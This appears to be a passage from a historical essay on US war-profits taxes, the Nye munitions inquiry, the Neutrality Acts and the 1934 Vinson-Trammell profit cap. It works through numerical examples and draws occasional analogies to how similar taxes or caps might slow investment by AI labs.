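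His plan would have removed all of the owners' wartime profit, and with it their financial reason to produce more. The government would then have had to order factories to keep working. Baruch and MacArthur wanted to avoid this, so both left owners some profit to encourage them to cooperate.

Peace organizations opposed all the plans. They told the commission that preparing the economy for war encouraged people to think of war as normal. On this view, even a plan that eliminated profit could make war more likely.

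### A tax of 95 percent

The commission reported in December 1931 that it had a plan to minimize war profits and largely equalize the burdens of war. It made its final recommendations in the War Policies Commission's six-page *Report* (1932), dated March 7. All but one member supported the majority's view.

The commission recommended a constitutional amendment to make clear that Congress could stabilize prices and prevent profiteering in wartime. Until the states ratified it, the commission wanted a law letting the President stabilize prices, reorganize the government, compel companies to accept war orders, and take property without paying the owner any profit due to the war. The commission did not require Baruch's general freeze, though the President could presumably have ordered one under these powers. It rejected La Guardia's approach and urged Congress not to consider an amendment allowing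 seizure without compensation.

The commission also proposed a wartime tax of 95 percent on all income above the average of the previous three years. It would apply to individuals as well as corporations, with "proper adjustments" for money spent on plant for war purposes. Like the 80 percent tax of 1918, this was a war-profits tax, but it did not depend on invested capital.

The example company from the First World War had averaged $8 million a year in profit before the war and earned $40 million in 1918. The 95 percent tax would take $30.4 million of the $32 million excess. Before ordinary tax, the company would keep $9.6 million, only $1.6 million more than its prewar average, compared with about $16 million after the special tax of 1918.

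Two other companies with the same wartime profit could fare very differently:

| Average profit in the previous three years | Excess in wartime | Tax at 95 percent | Left before ordinary tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40.0 million | $38.0 million | $2.0 million |
| $8 million | $32.0 million | $30.4 million | $9.6 million |
| $30 million | $10.0 million | $9.5 million | $30.5 million |

The baseline was especially awkward in 1932, during the Great Depression. If war had come then, a company recovering from a slump would have paid a 95 percent tax even on profits that had been ordinary in the 1920s.

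It would also have favored companies that sold arms to other countries before the United States entered a war. For a war that began in 1917, the baseline would have been the average profit from 1914 to 1916, and DuPont's profits had already soared in 1915 and 1916. If its 1914 profit was close to its pre-war average, its baseline would have been about $48 million, and it could have earned that much every year of the war without paying the 95 percent tax. The 1918 act avoided this problem by using 1911 to 1913 as its baseline.

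The words "proper adjustments" could have determined whether the tax slowed production. Suppose the example company could build a new plant that costs $10 million and would earn 8 percent a year, or $800,000. All of this income would be above the company's earlier average, so without an adjustment the owners would keep $40,000, a return of 0.4 percent. They would probably not build the plant. The taxes of 1917 and 1918 discouraged such investment less because the exempt amount generally grew with a company's capital.

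If the adjustment exempted a normal return on the new plant, the owners would keep all $800,000. A more generous rule might let the company deduct the whole $10 million from its wartime profit at once. That would cut its tax by $9.5 million, so the owners would pay only $500,000 for the plant. Depending on the rule, the same 95 percent rate could stop a company from building a plant or cover almost all of its cost. Anyone designing a tax to slow AI would have to make the same choice about the labs' data centers.

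### The Treasury's reply

On March 8, the day after the commission made its recommendations, the Senate asked the Treasury for its opinion of the tax. Secretary Ogden Mills replied in June in the Treasury Department's *War-profits tax* (1932). He agreed that an ideal tax would collect all the profit due to the war. But according to Hensel and McClung's summary of his reply, he concluded from experience in the First World War that the commission's version was unworkable.

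Mills pointed out that some war profit was not available in cash, because companies had put it into inventories and larger factories. If $15 million of the example company's $40 million had gone into steel and machinery, it would have $25 million in cash and a tax bill of $30.4 million, so it would have to borrow or sell something to pay. If prices fell after the war, it might also have paid tax on steel now worth less than its recorded value. Congress could have eased these difficulties by allowing delayed payment and a generous loss offset. A price freeze would also have helped by limiting gains from holding goods while their prices rose.

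He also considered 5 percent too small a margin for error, since nobody could calculate profits exactly. The example company keeps only $1.6 million of its wartime increase. If its accountants have overstated its profit by $2 million (5 percent of the reported total), perhaps by underestimating the wear on its machines, its true profit is $38 million but it still owes $30.4 million in tax. That leaves it with $7.6 million, less than it averaged before the war.

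Mills also thought the main alternative, going back to invested capital as the measure of a normal return, was very unsatisfactory and "should not be used again except as a last resort." The Treasury had only just settled the Newport News shipyard's 1917 taxes, after fourteen years. His objections left little room for any tax at a very high rate, because both of the usual ways to measure excess profit seemed too unreliable.

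The rate could also cause great hardship for individuals. Someone who had averaged $2,000 a year during the Depression and then took a $4,000 job in a war plant would owe $1,900 of the increase in tax and keep only $100, perhaps for working longer hours in another city. If applied to ordinary workers, the tax could have discouraged them from taking the jobs that war production needed.

Finally, Mills worried that companies would pay excessive salaries to avoid the tax. At a rate of 95 percent, a $100,000 raise for a manager would cost the owners only $5,000. But the commission wanted to tax individuals too. If the manager already earned at least his own three-year average, he would owe $95,000 on the raise, and the Treasury would lose nothing. The tactic would still work for someone whose income had fallen well below that average, and companies could still waste money on things that no employee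 received as income.

### Did anyone expect less profit to mean less war?

The commission mainly pursued fairness. Its chairman spoke of equal burdens, and it proposed the 95 percent tax to limit profits, although the tax would also have raised revenue. Hensel and McClung note that most of its recommendations dealt with buying war supplies quickly and in an orderly way.

Baruch had argued in his magazine article that taking the profit out of war would also discourage it, calling this "a long step toward creating an economic detestation of war." He made a somewhat different claim to the commission, that passing his proposals into law would warn the world that the United States would fight its next war well organized, without inflation and "with no war profit to any man." This might deter a foreign enemy whether or not American companies wanted war less.

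Neither Tobin and Bidwell nor Hensel and McClung report any witness who told the commission directly that companies would push less for war if they could not profit from it. Brandes finds that the idea was gaining ground among civilians at the time, some of whom believed that a plan promising large contracts with little restraint on profits would bring on the war it was meant to prepare for. The commission did not base its recommendations on this idea. It asked the War and Navy Departments to keep planning for mobilization, with regular review by a congressional committee, despite the peace groups' warning that such planning was itself dangerous.

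The tax might still have weakened the motive as a side effect, since the example company would have gained $1.6 million a year from war instead of $32 million. But the tax would have begun only when the United States went to war, so it would not have applied to what shipbuilders earned from a peacetime naval buildup, the business Shearer said they had paid him to protect. For arms makers already supplying a foreign war, it would even have made their earlier profits more valuable, because those profits raised the exempt amount.

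### What became of the proposals

The Legion's leaders praised the commission's "splendid work" and urged Congress to enact its proposals. Critics in Congress objected that the commission had not proposed drafting capital and industry, and that its plan would guarantee businessmen their peacetime profits while other people fought. The tax did allow this, since a company that had earned $30 million a year in peacetime could keep earning the same amount in wartime without owing any of the tax.

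Congress passed neither the amendment nor the tax, although a 1937 bill proposed the 95 percent rate again. In December 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt chose Baruch to lead a group that would draft new war-profits legislation. The group was to base its program on the commission's 1932 report, according to the newspaper report *War-Time Prices*. Senator Nye's committee was already investigating the munitions industry. Its members were openly irritated by the announcement, and some suspected Roosevelt was trying to head off their inquiry.

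## The Nye Committee and the war-profits bills of 1935 to 1939

Gerald Nye, a Republican senator from North Dakota, thought that the hope of profit had helped draw the United States into the First World War. According to Brandes, Nye told a peace conference in 1930 that wars came from fear, jealousy and the aims of people who hoped to make money from them. If he was right, a law against war profits might prevent a war as well as make one fairer. His committee investigated the claim from 1934 to 1936 and drafted a tax so severe that many companies would have earned less in wartime than in peace.

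### The case against arms makers and bankers

Critics accused the arms industry of bribing officials, spreading war scares and working against disarmament to sell more weapons. They also blamed bankers for American entry into the First World War. Britain and France had bought American goods with borrowed money, and might never repay it if they lost. The New York bank J. P. Morgan & Co. had encouraged the loans. As Time's *The Congress* summarized the charge, Wall Street "needed U. S. troops in the field to secure repayment."

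By the early 1930s many Americans were ready to believe this. The historian C. Hartley Grattan had argued in a 1929 book that the war had economic causes. The book sold only about a thousand copies but, according to Brandes, influenced more popular ones. In March 1934 *Fortune* published "Arms and the Men," an attack on the arms trade that several newspapers reprinted. The Senate voted for an investigation the following month. Dorothy Detzer of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had suggested combining Nye's proposed inquiry with a resolution, backed by the American Legion, on taking the profit out of war.

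The committee had seven members. It held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*, a short history of the inquiry.

### Salesmen and arms races

The Senate Munitions Committee published its main findings in February 1936 in its *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry*. It found that almost every American arms company it investigated had at times used something close to bribery to win foreign orders. It found no company that had supported a proposal to limit arms, and several that had worked against such proposals.

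Salesmen also played rival governments off against each other. When Colombia and Peru were in conflict, arms companies told each what the other planned to buy. In China, Boeing's agent sold ten planes to the government in Canton and reported that the deal was "quite a stimulant" to sales to its rival in Nanking. An executive of Electric Boat, which had sold submarines to Peru, complained of "the pernicious activities of our State Department" after American diplomats helped Peru and Chile resume relations. Another company's salesman wrote that in his business "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living."

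Something similar happened in the United States while Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill. The president of a Maine shipyard asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese threat, although another paper had already discredited the story's source.

This is good evidence that arms companies profited from arms races and tried to encourage them, but weaker evidence that they caused wars, because the governments they sold to had their own reasons to arm. Before the hearings began, the chief investigator, Stephen Raushenbush, admitted that his staff had not yet found anyone going around South America "selling them wars." In its final report, the committee conceded that the evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started any war. It also blamed the War Department for encouraging sales of modern weapons abroad to keep the companies in business until the United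 States needed them.

### What the committee could not show about 1917

Newton Baker, the wartime Secretary of War, pointed out that in 1914 the United States had no arms industry powerful enough to dictate its policy. According to Brandes, the committee's investigators confirmed this, but the committee kept the finding confidential. The investigators also looked for signs that the industry had controlled newspapers. In Iowa, which had almost no military business, daily papers that favored building up the armed forces outnumbered those opposed by eight to one.

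The loans to the Allies were very large. But Robert Lansing, Wilson's Secretary of State, observed at the time that public opinion already strongly favored Britain, and the bankers had been pro-British before their war profits began to rise. The loans cannot have caused opinions that people already held. They might still have made it harder for Wilson to change course later, but the committee could not show that they did.

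Lansing later argued that businessmen who were profiting from the European war had opposed American entry. They had a financial reason to do so. DuPont, for example, earned $82.1 million in 1916, while the United States was neutral and before Congress imposed heavy taxes on war profits. An arms exporter might want the war to last without the United States joining it, but a bank that had lent to the Allies could gain from American entry, because American troops could help the Allies win and repay their loans.

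The investigation ended in early 1936, after Nye accused the late President Wilson of misleading the country about secret agreements among the Allies. Democratic senators were furious. Carter Glass, who had criticized the excess-profits tax as Treasury Secretary, pounded his desk until his knuckles bled, and the Senate cut off the committee's funding.

Later historians have mostly rejected the claim about 1917. The U.S. Senate history says that the committee found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy. Brandes accuses the committee of ignoring inconvenient facts and attacking people's characters. Others think its work on the arms trade deserves more credit. Shorten argues in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that the committee concentrated on companies that fueled wars in South America and helped rearm Germany. In *The Senate Munitions Inquiry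 of the 1930s*, Coulter credits the committee with an early analysis of what Americans later called the military-industrial complex.

These judgments are compatible, since the committee had much better evidence about the arms trade of its own day than about 1917. Its findings on the arms trade are also closer to the AI race, because they concern sellers who gain when each of two rivals fears falling behind.

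### A tax to turn businessmen against war

The journalist John T. Flynn, who advised the committee, expected heavy wartime taxes to make businessmen oppose war and use their influence to keep the country out of it. *The Nation*, a magazine that shared his hopes, predicted that "Business men would become our leading pacifists." For this to work, Congress had to pass the tax before a war began, so that companies would know in advance what they stood to lose. Flynn's plan capped personal income at $10,000 a year in wartime and took all business profit above 3 percent of invested capital.

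The committee put a slightly milder version into H.R. 5529, a bill that the House had passed in April 1935 with the support of the Legion and Bernard Baruch. The House version taxed all excess profits earned during a war at 100 percent, but a congressional tax expert called the bill "a mere skeleton." Nye's committee thought the bill relied too much on price-fixing and replaced its tax provisions with a complete wartime revenue act.

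The same expert explained the new corporate tax to senators in the Finance Committee's hearings on the bill, *To Prevent Profiteering in War* (1936). Its brackets were based on a company's declared value, which the company had reported in 1934 for a tax on its capital stock. The tax took 15 percent of profit up to 2 percent of that value, 25 percent of profit between 2 and 6 percent, and all profit above 6 percent. A company could therefore keep profit equal to at most 4.7 percent of its declared value, with 1.7 percent from the first bracket and 3 percent from the second.

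Suppose the example company from the First World War had declared a value of $100 million, equal to its capital. It would have kept $4.7 million of its $40 million wartime profit. In peacetime, it would have kept $6.8 million of its average $8 million profit after an ordinary tax of 15 percent. Its owners would therefore have made about $2.1 million a year less in wartime, whereas under the War Policies Commission's 95 percent tax they would still have made slightly more.

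But a company that earned less than about 5.5 percent of its declared value in peacetime, as many did during the Depression, could still earn more in a war. The tax also left a worried lender's motive intact, because it applied to wartime income and not to the money the lender feared losing. It also did not apply to what an exporter earned from a foreign war while the United States was neutral.

Rich individuals would have lost much more. A married man who made $1 million would have kept a little less than $20,000. "It is pretty hard on some of us," said Senator Tom Connally of Texas, who chaired the hearings.

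The tax base was also unreliable. The committee had chosen declared value to avoid the disputes over invested capital that followed the First World War, but companies had picked their figures largely to save tax. A study of 14 large corporations found declared values ranging from 19 percent to 227 percent of book value. Two companies, each with a book value of $100 million and a profit of $40 million, could therefore have kept $0.9 million and $10.7 million respectively.

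### Baruch's objection

Baruch objected to such a low limit in a letter to the committee on April 12, 1935. Witnesses had spoken of a new war psychology that would keep industry working without much profit. Baruch replied that American industry ran on investment and profit, and that there was "no proof that it will run on psychology." He said the country should not wait until an enemy was at the gates to find out. Investors, he wrote, would not "run the extreme risks of war production for a fraction of 3 per cent." Hensel and McClung, who quote the letter, call this an elementary truth.

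The 3 percent matches the limit in Flynn's plan. Baruch presumably wrote of a fraction because shareholders would also owe income tax on their dividends.

His argument depends on the risk that a war plant becomes worthless. Suppose investors put $100 into a gunpowder factory for a year. If the war continues, they get back $103, but if peace comes early, they lose everything. Even a 3 percent chance of early peace means they lose money on average, since 97 percent of $103 is $99.91. If the chance is 10 percent, they need a return of about 11 percent to break even. A limit on profit removes the high returns that would offset the possible loss, and investors can buy government bonds instead.

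Baruch's objection is strongest against a law that limits investors' gains but leaves them to bear the losses. The government could take on that risk by paying for the factory or guaranteeing investors against loss. Nye wanted to go further and have the government own the arms plants, and he introduced a bill to do this in 1937.

The Senate Munitions Committee's *Munitions Industry* (1936) warns that industry could in effect go on strike by withholding production until the government offered better terms. It also reports that a War Department witness did not "know how to take the profits out of war" and still get the supplies the Army needed.

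The congressional subcommittee that considered the tax in 1936 largely agreed with Baruch. It called the idea that patriotism might replace profit "a conjecture which should not be tested at a time of war." It also quoted an earlier statement by Nye's own committee that steady output was "far more important than eliminating profiteering." Even the people who most wanted to remove the motive for war were unwilling to slow production once a war had begun. Someone who wants to slow AI can accept Baruch's reasoning and favor the tax for that reason, since it would achieve its purpose if investors refused to pay for new data centers at a return of 3 percent.

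The subcommittee wrote a milder tax. A company would owe 77 percent of its profit if it kept all the money and nothing if it paid everything out as dividends. Shareholders would then owe tax on those dividends at rates of up to 90 percent. The bill would thus have heavily taxed profits that a company reinvested in its business. To protect production, the subcommittee also let companies write off the cost of war plants, a write-off that Nye's committee had opposed.

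The full Finance Committee reported the bill on June 10, 1936, ten days before Congress adjourned. By then the Senate's version had little in common with the bill the House had passed more than a year earlier, and the Senate let it lapse.

### The rival bills of 1937

Early in 1937 senators introduced two competing bills. The Legion, Baruch and the Secretaries of War and the Navy supported the Sheppard-May bill. Its Senate version copied the War Policies Commission's tax of 95 percent on income above the average of the previous three years, with "proper adjustments" for spending on war plants. Nye's bill again used declared value as the base and taxed all corporate profit above 6 percent of it at 100 percent.

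The table compares what the example company would keep of its $40 million profit. It assumes a declared value of $100 million and, for the House bill, that "excess" meant profit above the prewar average.

| Bill | Normal return | Main rate | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5529, House version | Prewar average | 100 percent | $8.0 million |
| H.R. 5529, Nye Committee version | 6 percent of declared value, itself taxed at 15 and 25 percent | 100 percent | $4.7 million |
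| H.R. 5529, Finance subcommittee version | None | Up to 77 percent, depending on dividends | $9.2 million if it pays no dividends |
| Nye bill | 6 percent of declared value | 100 percent | At most $6.0 million |
| Sheppard-May bill, Senate version | Average of the previous three years | 95 percent | $9.6 million |

The Senate took no action on Nye's bill. His ally Homer Bone of Washington introduced a similar one with 26 other senators in 1938 and another with 49 others in 1939, so 50 of the 96 senators sponsored the 1939 bill. The War and Navy Departments opposed it, arguing that such a sweeping law would change the whole economy just as war broke out, and the Senate set it aside too.

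The Sheppard-May bill had the military's support, but its tax remained unsettled. The Secretary of War declined to comment on the 95 percent rate and warned that any tax "must not remove the incentive to produce." The House version named no rate but called for a tax on all profits above a "fair normal return" that Congress would fix later, and told the Treasury to study how to do it. Hensel and McClung call this "a pious expression of hope." President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law against wartime profiteering in January 1938, and a House committee approved the bill that March, but neither version became law. The only result of his request was that Congress extended an existing profit cap to more naval contracts.

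### Profits that rise before the war

Nye and Senator Ernest Lundeen of Minnesota attacked the Sheppard-May bill in a minority report in 1937. They thought it offered something to everyone, and they objected specifically to its three-year average. The United States might again stay out of a foreign war for several years while its companies sold goods to the countries at war. Prices and profits would rise. If the United States then entered the war, those high profits would count as normal, and many contractors would owe little or no special tax.

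Suppose a company earns $8 million a year in peacetime. A war abroad raises its profit to $20 million, then $30 million, then $40 million. The United States enters the war in the fourth year, and the company earns $44 million:

| Baseline | Exempt profit | Tax at 95 percent | Profit left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous three years | $30 million | $13.3 million | $30.7 million |
| Peacetime | $8 million | $34.2 million | $9.8 million |

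With the three-year baseline, the tax takes only 37 percent of the $36 million that war has added to the company's yearly profit, and none of the extra $66 million the company earned in the three years before the United States entered the war.

The average could also have encouraged the trade that Nye blamed for drawing the country into war. Each extra dollar of profit in a baseline year raises the exemption by a third of a dollar, which saves the company about 32 cents of tax in each year the United States is at war. If the war lasts three years, the company saves 95 cents, so a dollar earned from a foreign war in a baseline year is worth almost two dollars.

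Using fixed baseline years from before the foreign war, as the 1918 act did, would have avoided this problem, but profits from those years are a poor guide to what a fast-growing company would normally earn.

A tax on AI profits would face the same problem if lawmakers debated it for years and then used recent profits as the baseline. Labs that expected the tax would gain by raising their profits early. They might sell more, but they could also do less research, since research costs reduce profit.

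### The Neutrality Acts

Congress did restrict the arms trade itself. Suspicion that private business had pushed the country into the First World War led lawmakers to draft limits on arms sales and loans, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*. The Neutrality Act of August 1935 banned arms exports to all countries at war once the President officially recognized the war. It also required arms exporters to get licenses from a new National Munitions Control Board. In 1936, a second act banned loans to countries at war. The 1937 act kept both bans and set conditions on trade in other goods. One condition, which lasted two years, let the President bar American ships from carrying those goods.

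Unlike the proposed taxes, these laws applied while the United States was still neutral. The ban on loans stopped banks from acquiring a large stake in one side's victory. The laws also took away a company's sales to the warring countries, while the taxes would have taken only part of its profit.

The embargo worked only within narrow limits. In its first two months the board approved 132 licenses for exports to 34 countries, but none for Italy or Ethiopia, which were at war. Italy kept buying American oil, copper and steel, which the law did not cover, and an attempt in 1936 to hold those exports to normal levels failed. The embargo hurt Ethiopia more than Italy, because Ethiopia had hardly any arms industry of its own. When Japan invaded China in 1937, neither country declared war. Roosevelt chose not to apply the law, so American companies could keep selling arms to both.

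Companies that broke an embargo could face serious penalties. Brandes reports that the aircraft company Curtiss-Wright paid a $282,000 fine for evading restrictions on sales to Bolivia, and that some of its officials went to jail.

The embargo lasted until a war began in which most Americans favored one side. After Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Roosevelt asked Congress to repeal the embargo, arguing that it helped the aggressor. In November Congress let Britain and France buy American arms if they paid cash and carried them away in their own ships. In March 1941 it passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the government supply weapons without immediate payment. American companies were again filling orders for a foreign war before the United States entered it in December 1941. Nye and Lundeen had warned that such years would inflate the baseline.

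## The profit cap on warships and aircraft, 1934 to 1940

The Vinson-Trammell Act of March 27, 1934, authorized a larger Navy and made private builders return any profit above 10 percent of a contract's price. This limit was already in force while Congress argued over the broader war-profits bills of the 1930s. Percentage caps of this kind were the only limit on arms profits that Congress put into operation between the expiry of the old excess-profits tax and 1940.

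Opponents of a bigger Navy forced the cap into the bill during a late-night session. Brandes says the responsible committees never debated it. Like Claude Kitchin in 1916, the cap's supporters disliked the arms buildup as well as the profits.

### What contractors could keep

The cap covered Navy ships and aircraft, including subcontracts worth more than $10,000. Contractors had to open their books to government auditors, and the Treasury could collect any unpaid excess profit as it did income tax. In the same act, the U.S. Congress (1934) reserved part of the work for government shipyards and aircraft factories, so the Navy did not depend entirely on private companies.

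Congress changed the terms three times, as Hensel and McClung describe:

| Date | Main change | Profit the contractor could keep |
|---|---|---|
| March 1934 | Cap begins | 10 percent of each contract's price |
| June 1936 | Contractors may combine a year's contracts and carry a loss forward one year | 10 percent of the year's combined prices |
| April 1939 | Cap extends to Army aircraft | 10 percent on ships, 12 percent on aircraft |
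| June 1940 | Cap applies only to contracts above $25,000 | 8 percent of price or 8.7 percent of cost, whichever is lower |

The 1936 change let contractors offset a loss on one contract against the profit on another. A shipyard with two $10 million contracts in one year might make $2 million on the first and lose $1 million on the second. Under the original act it would have returned $1 million from the first contract and ended the year with no profit. After 1936 it could keep its combined profit of $1 million, because the limit on $20 million of work was $2 million. From 1939 an aircraft maker that earned less than 12 percent could also add the shortfall to its limit over the next four years.

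The cap ignored how much money a contractor had invested. Two companies with $10 million contracts could each keep $1 million in profit, which would be a 50 percent return for a company that needed a $2 million plant but only 5 percent for one that needed a $20 million plant. The coverage was also arbitrary. Brandes points out that the cap applied to machine guns for airplanes but not to machine guns for tanks.

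### Why a cap weakens the reason to save money

A shipyard with a $10 million contract could keep at most $1 million under the original cap. With a $12 million contract, it could keep $1.2 million. The table shows what this meant for a yard that cut its costs and for one that let them rise:

| Contract price | Cost | Profit before the cap | Returned | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $9 million | $1 million | None | $1 million |
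| $10 million | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $12 million | $10.8 million | $1.2 million | None | $1.2 million |

Once the yard has reached the limit, it gains nothing from cutting its costs by another $1 million, whereas under the 80 percent tax of 1918 a company kept 20 cents of each dollar it saved, before ordinary tax.

The yard needed the Navy's agreement to charge the higher price. Competition from other yards would normally keep the price down, but Lewis Compton, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, told joint hearings in August 1940 that the cap had reduced competition, because small companies could not afford the lawyers and accountants they needed to comply (House Ways and Means Committee and Senate Finance Committee, *Excess Profits Taxation, 1940*, 1940). The Navy also used audited costs from earlier work to judge new prices, so a yard that built one ship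 cheaply could expect a lower price, and a lower limit on its profit, for the next.

The rule of June 1940 was worse in this respect. On a $10 million contract that cost $9.2 million to carry out, both formulas allowed a profit of about $800,000. If the contractor cut the cost to $8 million, the limit fell to 8.7 percent of that, or $696,000, so saving $1.2 million would have reduced its profit by about $104,000.

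In a related 1936 law, which applied the 10 percent cap to merchant ships, Congress tried to prevent padding by ruling that no salary above $25,000 a year could count in full as a cost. Rules like this can exclude obvious extravagance, but an auditor would find it much harder to prove that a yard could have built a hull with fewer workers. A similar profit cap, set as a percentage of cost, would give an AI lab a reason to buy more computing power, since each extra dollar of spending would raise the profit the lab could keep.

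### What the cap recovered

In the act's first six years, the Treasury recovered $3.7 million from 2,577 contracts and subcontracts, according to Brandes, or an average of about $1,400 each. By August 1942 it had assessed roughly $7.45 million on contracts for Navy ships and aircraft. Hensel and McClung cite the second figure and say the act failed even in peacetime.

A small yield alone does not show whether the cap worked. The cap could have persuaded builders to charge less, leaving little excess profit for the Treasury to collect. It could also have encouraged them to spend the excess, which would have left just as little.

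Hensel and McClung also cite as evidence later investigations that found very large profits at certain contractors. One of these, by the House Naval Affairs Committee, mainly covered January 1940 to November 1941. But when Congress suspended the cap in October 1940, it also released most contracts signed since the start of that year, along with older ones that were still unfinished. Many of the profits the committee examined were therefore no longer subject to the cap, so they are weak evidence of how well it had worked.

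The committee's totals also showed modest profits. Time's *The Profiteering* reported that 1,228 of the most important contractors had made $287.9 million on $3.89 billion of Navy work, or 7.4 percent, slightly below the limit that Congress had just suspended. Some companies could still have made much more than the average, and more than half of the contractors that received the committee's questionnaire had not yet replied.

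### The delays of 1940

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, Congress gave the Army about $400 million for more than 4,000 planes. Almost seven weeks later, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told the joint hearings that the Army had signed contracts for only 33. This looked like the strike by industry that the Senate Munitions Committee had warned of in 1936.

Contractors objected mainly to the cap, which Congress had cut from 12 to 8 percent for aircraft while the Army was negotiating, and to the slow write-off of new plants. A company had to deduct the cost of a factory from its profits over the factory's expected life, rather than all in the year it was built. Stimson gave the example of a manufacturer who had to spread the cost over 20 years, even though the factory might be useless after three to five.

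The dispute over write-offs began before the cut in the cap. In November 1939 Consolidated Aircraft wanted to charge two-thirds of $1.8 million in new facilities to a single contract for Navy patrol bombers. The Navy would have allowed 60 percent, but the Treasury refused because the buildings would still be useful afterwards. Brandes writes that in the Cabinet argument that followed, President Roosevelt asked Navy Secretary Charles Edison whether he wanted to "just give Consolidated a handout," and Edison replied, "Well, I can't find any planes."

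The two complaints were connected because the write-off affected how much profit a contractor appeared to have made. Suppose a company receives $10 million for a one-year contract. It spends $6.2 million on labor and materials and $3 million on a plant that will be worthless when the contract ends. Its true profit is $800,000, the most the June 1940 cap allowed.

If the company may count only a twentieth of the plant's cost, or $150,000, its profit on paper is $3.65 million. The cap then allows it to keep about $550,000 of that and takes the other $3.1 million, although the company has already spent most of this money on the plant. The table shows what the company would have left under four combinations of rules. It assumes an ordinary income tax of 21 percent, close to the average at the time, and no excess-profits tax:

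| Plant cost counted | With the June 1940 cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth | Loss of about $2.4 million | Profit of about $30,000 |
| All of it | Profit of about $630,000 | Profit of about $630,000 |

Ending the cap would save this company from disaster but leave it almost no profit. A full write-off would solve the whole problem even with the cap in place. A company that expected a true profit above 8 percent would still have reason to object to the cap.

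The case in the bottom row was possible under the existing rules. According to *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen, 1944), an official history of war production, the Treasury was willing to count a plant's whole cost, less its scrap value, if the plant would have no further use. But it would decide this only after the contract was complete, so a contractor had to build the plant before knowing which row applied.

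### Was it the cap or the write-offs?

The best evidence that write-offs mattered apart from the cap comes from the Hercules Powder Company. Soon after war broke out in Europe, Britain and France tried to buy gunpowder from Hercules. The cap did not apply to powder or to foreign sales, so Hercules would have owed only ordinary tax on its profit. It still refused to build the $1.6 million factory it needed unless it could write off the cost quickly. DuPont had been just as unwilling to risk its own money on a powder plant in the First World War.

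There is also evidence against the cap. Compton described a nearly completed agreement for $10 million of naval guns. Six subcontractors for gears, castings and other parts "absolutely refused to accept the business" at 8 percent. In another case, an aircraft company had bid when the limit was 12 percent, and its subcontractors withdrew after Congress lowered it. Compton did not mention new plants in either case.

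The paperwork may have deterred small subcontractors more than the limit did. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was coordinating war production, said that a company did not want to keep separate records to prove its profit on a $25,000 order. He called the bookkeeping the most important part of the problem, "because nobody ever got any money back from them."

For the largest projects, though, witnesses repeatedly raised write-offs. A steelmaker had held off for a month on a plant for 60,000 tons of armor because it did not know how quickly it could deduct the cost. For the same reason, an engine maker would not spend $18 million on expansion. When a senator suggested that write-offs were contractors' main concern, Compton agreed. A *Washington Post* editorial that August, reprinted in a collection by the Tax Foundation (1940), also called doubt about recovering the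 cost of new plants the "chief reason" for contractors' reluctance.

Most of this testimony was secondhand. Stimson said there was no sign that industry was holding back, but he had not spoken to the manufacturers himself. The manufacturers also had a reason to exaggerate their difficulties, since they stood to gain from both changes.

Companies could also gain by waiting. In July the administration agreed to let them write off defense plants at 20 percent a year and said it would ask Congress to repeal the cap, according to Time's *State of Rearmament*. But the first draft of the law gave the faster write-off only to plants built or bought after July 10, so steelmakers that had put $6 million or $7 million into armor plants about two years earlier would not benefit. Time reported that U.S. Steel, Boeing and others were said to be delaying new plants while Congress considered the changes.

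The government prolonged the wait by insisting that Congress pass the write-offs together with a new excess-profits tax. The National Association of Manufacturers wanted the write-offs immediately and the tax later. Knudsen preferred to settle everything at once, even if that took slightly longer.

Brandes blames the cap for serious damage to the aircraft industry throughout the 1930s, though he says shipbuilding stayed on schedule. He dates the 12 percent limit to 1934, but it came in 1939, when Congress first applied the cap to Army planes. So the cap cannot explain why the Army had so few modern planes before that. Brandes also says Congress gave military aviation too little money, which is a more likely reason.

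### What happened when the cap ended

In September 1940 Congress removed the cap from aircraft. In October it suspended the cap on most ships too, in the law that created the new excess-profits tax. Aircraft production did not recover quickly, as it should have if the cap had been the main obstacle. Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy* found the industry "in an obvious mess" at the end of the year, needing more than five years to fill its orders at its current rate of deliveries. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because companies needed time to build factories and find parts.

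Many aircraft makers also wanted the government to give them new plants, as the British had done for some of them. Shipbuilders were also reluctant to spend their own money. For the contracts they signed in July 1940, they agreed to pay for about $658,000 of new facilities and asked the government to pay the full cost of another $20.1 million.

Officials had expected private investors to finance most of the expansion once the rules improved, but Allen concludes that public money played the dominant part. The main obstacle was the risk of owning a factory that nobody would need after the emergency, and even a quick write-off did not fully remove that risk. The cap also drove away some subcontractors, and the sudden cut to 8 percent made the delays worse.

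The cap remained law after the war because Congress had only suspended it. It stayed suspended for decades while later controls on defense profits were in force. When Congress abolished the board that ran those controls, the cap took effect again, according to *Profit Limitation Statutes* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO's *Profit Limitation Legislation* (1981) called the law unworkable and inequitable but still recommended having some profit limit ready for national emergencies.

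### The armor makers' refusal

The price limits that Congress set on naval armor from 1897 are a clearer case of a control stopping production. Under a limit of $300 a ton, the makers signed no contracts and produced no armor. They did sign contracts and produce armor at $400, though this was still much less than their earlier price. The lowest price they would accept was therefore probably between $300 and $400, unless the war with Spain had made them more willing to compromise.

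A price limit can force a company to sell at a loss, but a profit cap can do so only if the government undercounts the company's costs, such as the cost of a plant. This may be why shipbuilders worked under the 10 percent cap for years but armor makers would not work under the $300 price limit.

In 1897 Congress authorized the Navy to set up its own armor factory if private makers would not meet its price limit, and in 1900 it provided $4 million for one, but the Navy never built it. The 1900 law also dropped the price limit, which left the makers with little reason to accept a lower price.

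### If delay is the aim

In 1940 the cap led companies to put off large investments for weeks or months, even though nobody had forbidden them to build. Hensel and McClung count these delays among the cap's failings, as did the officials trying to rearm the country, but someone who wanted to slow AI would see them as a success.

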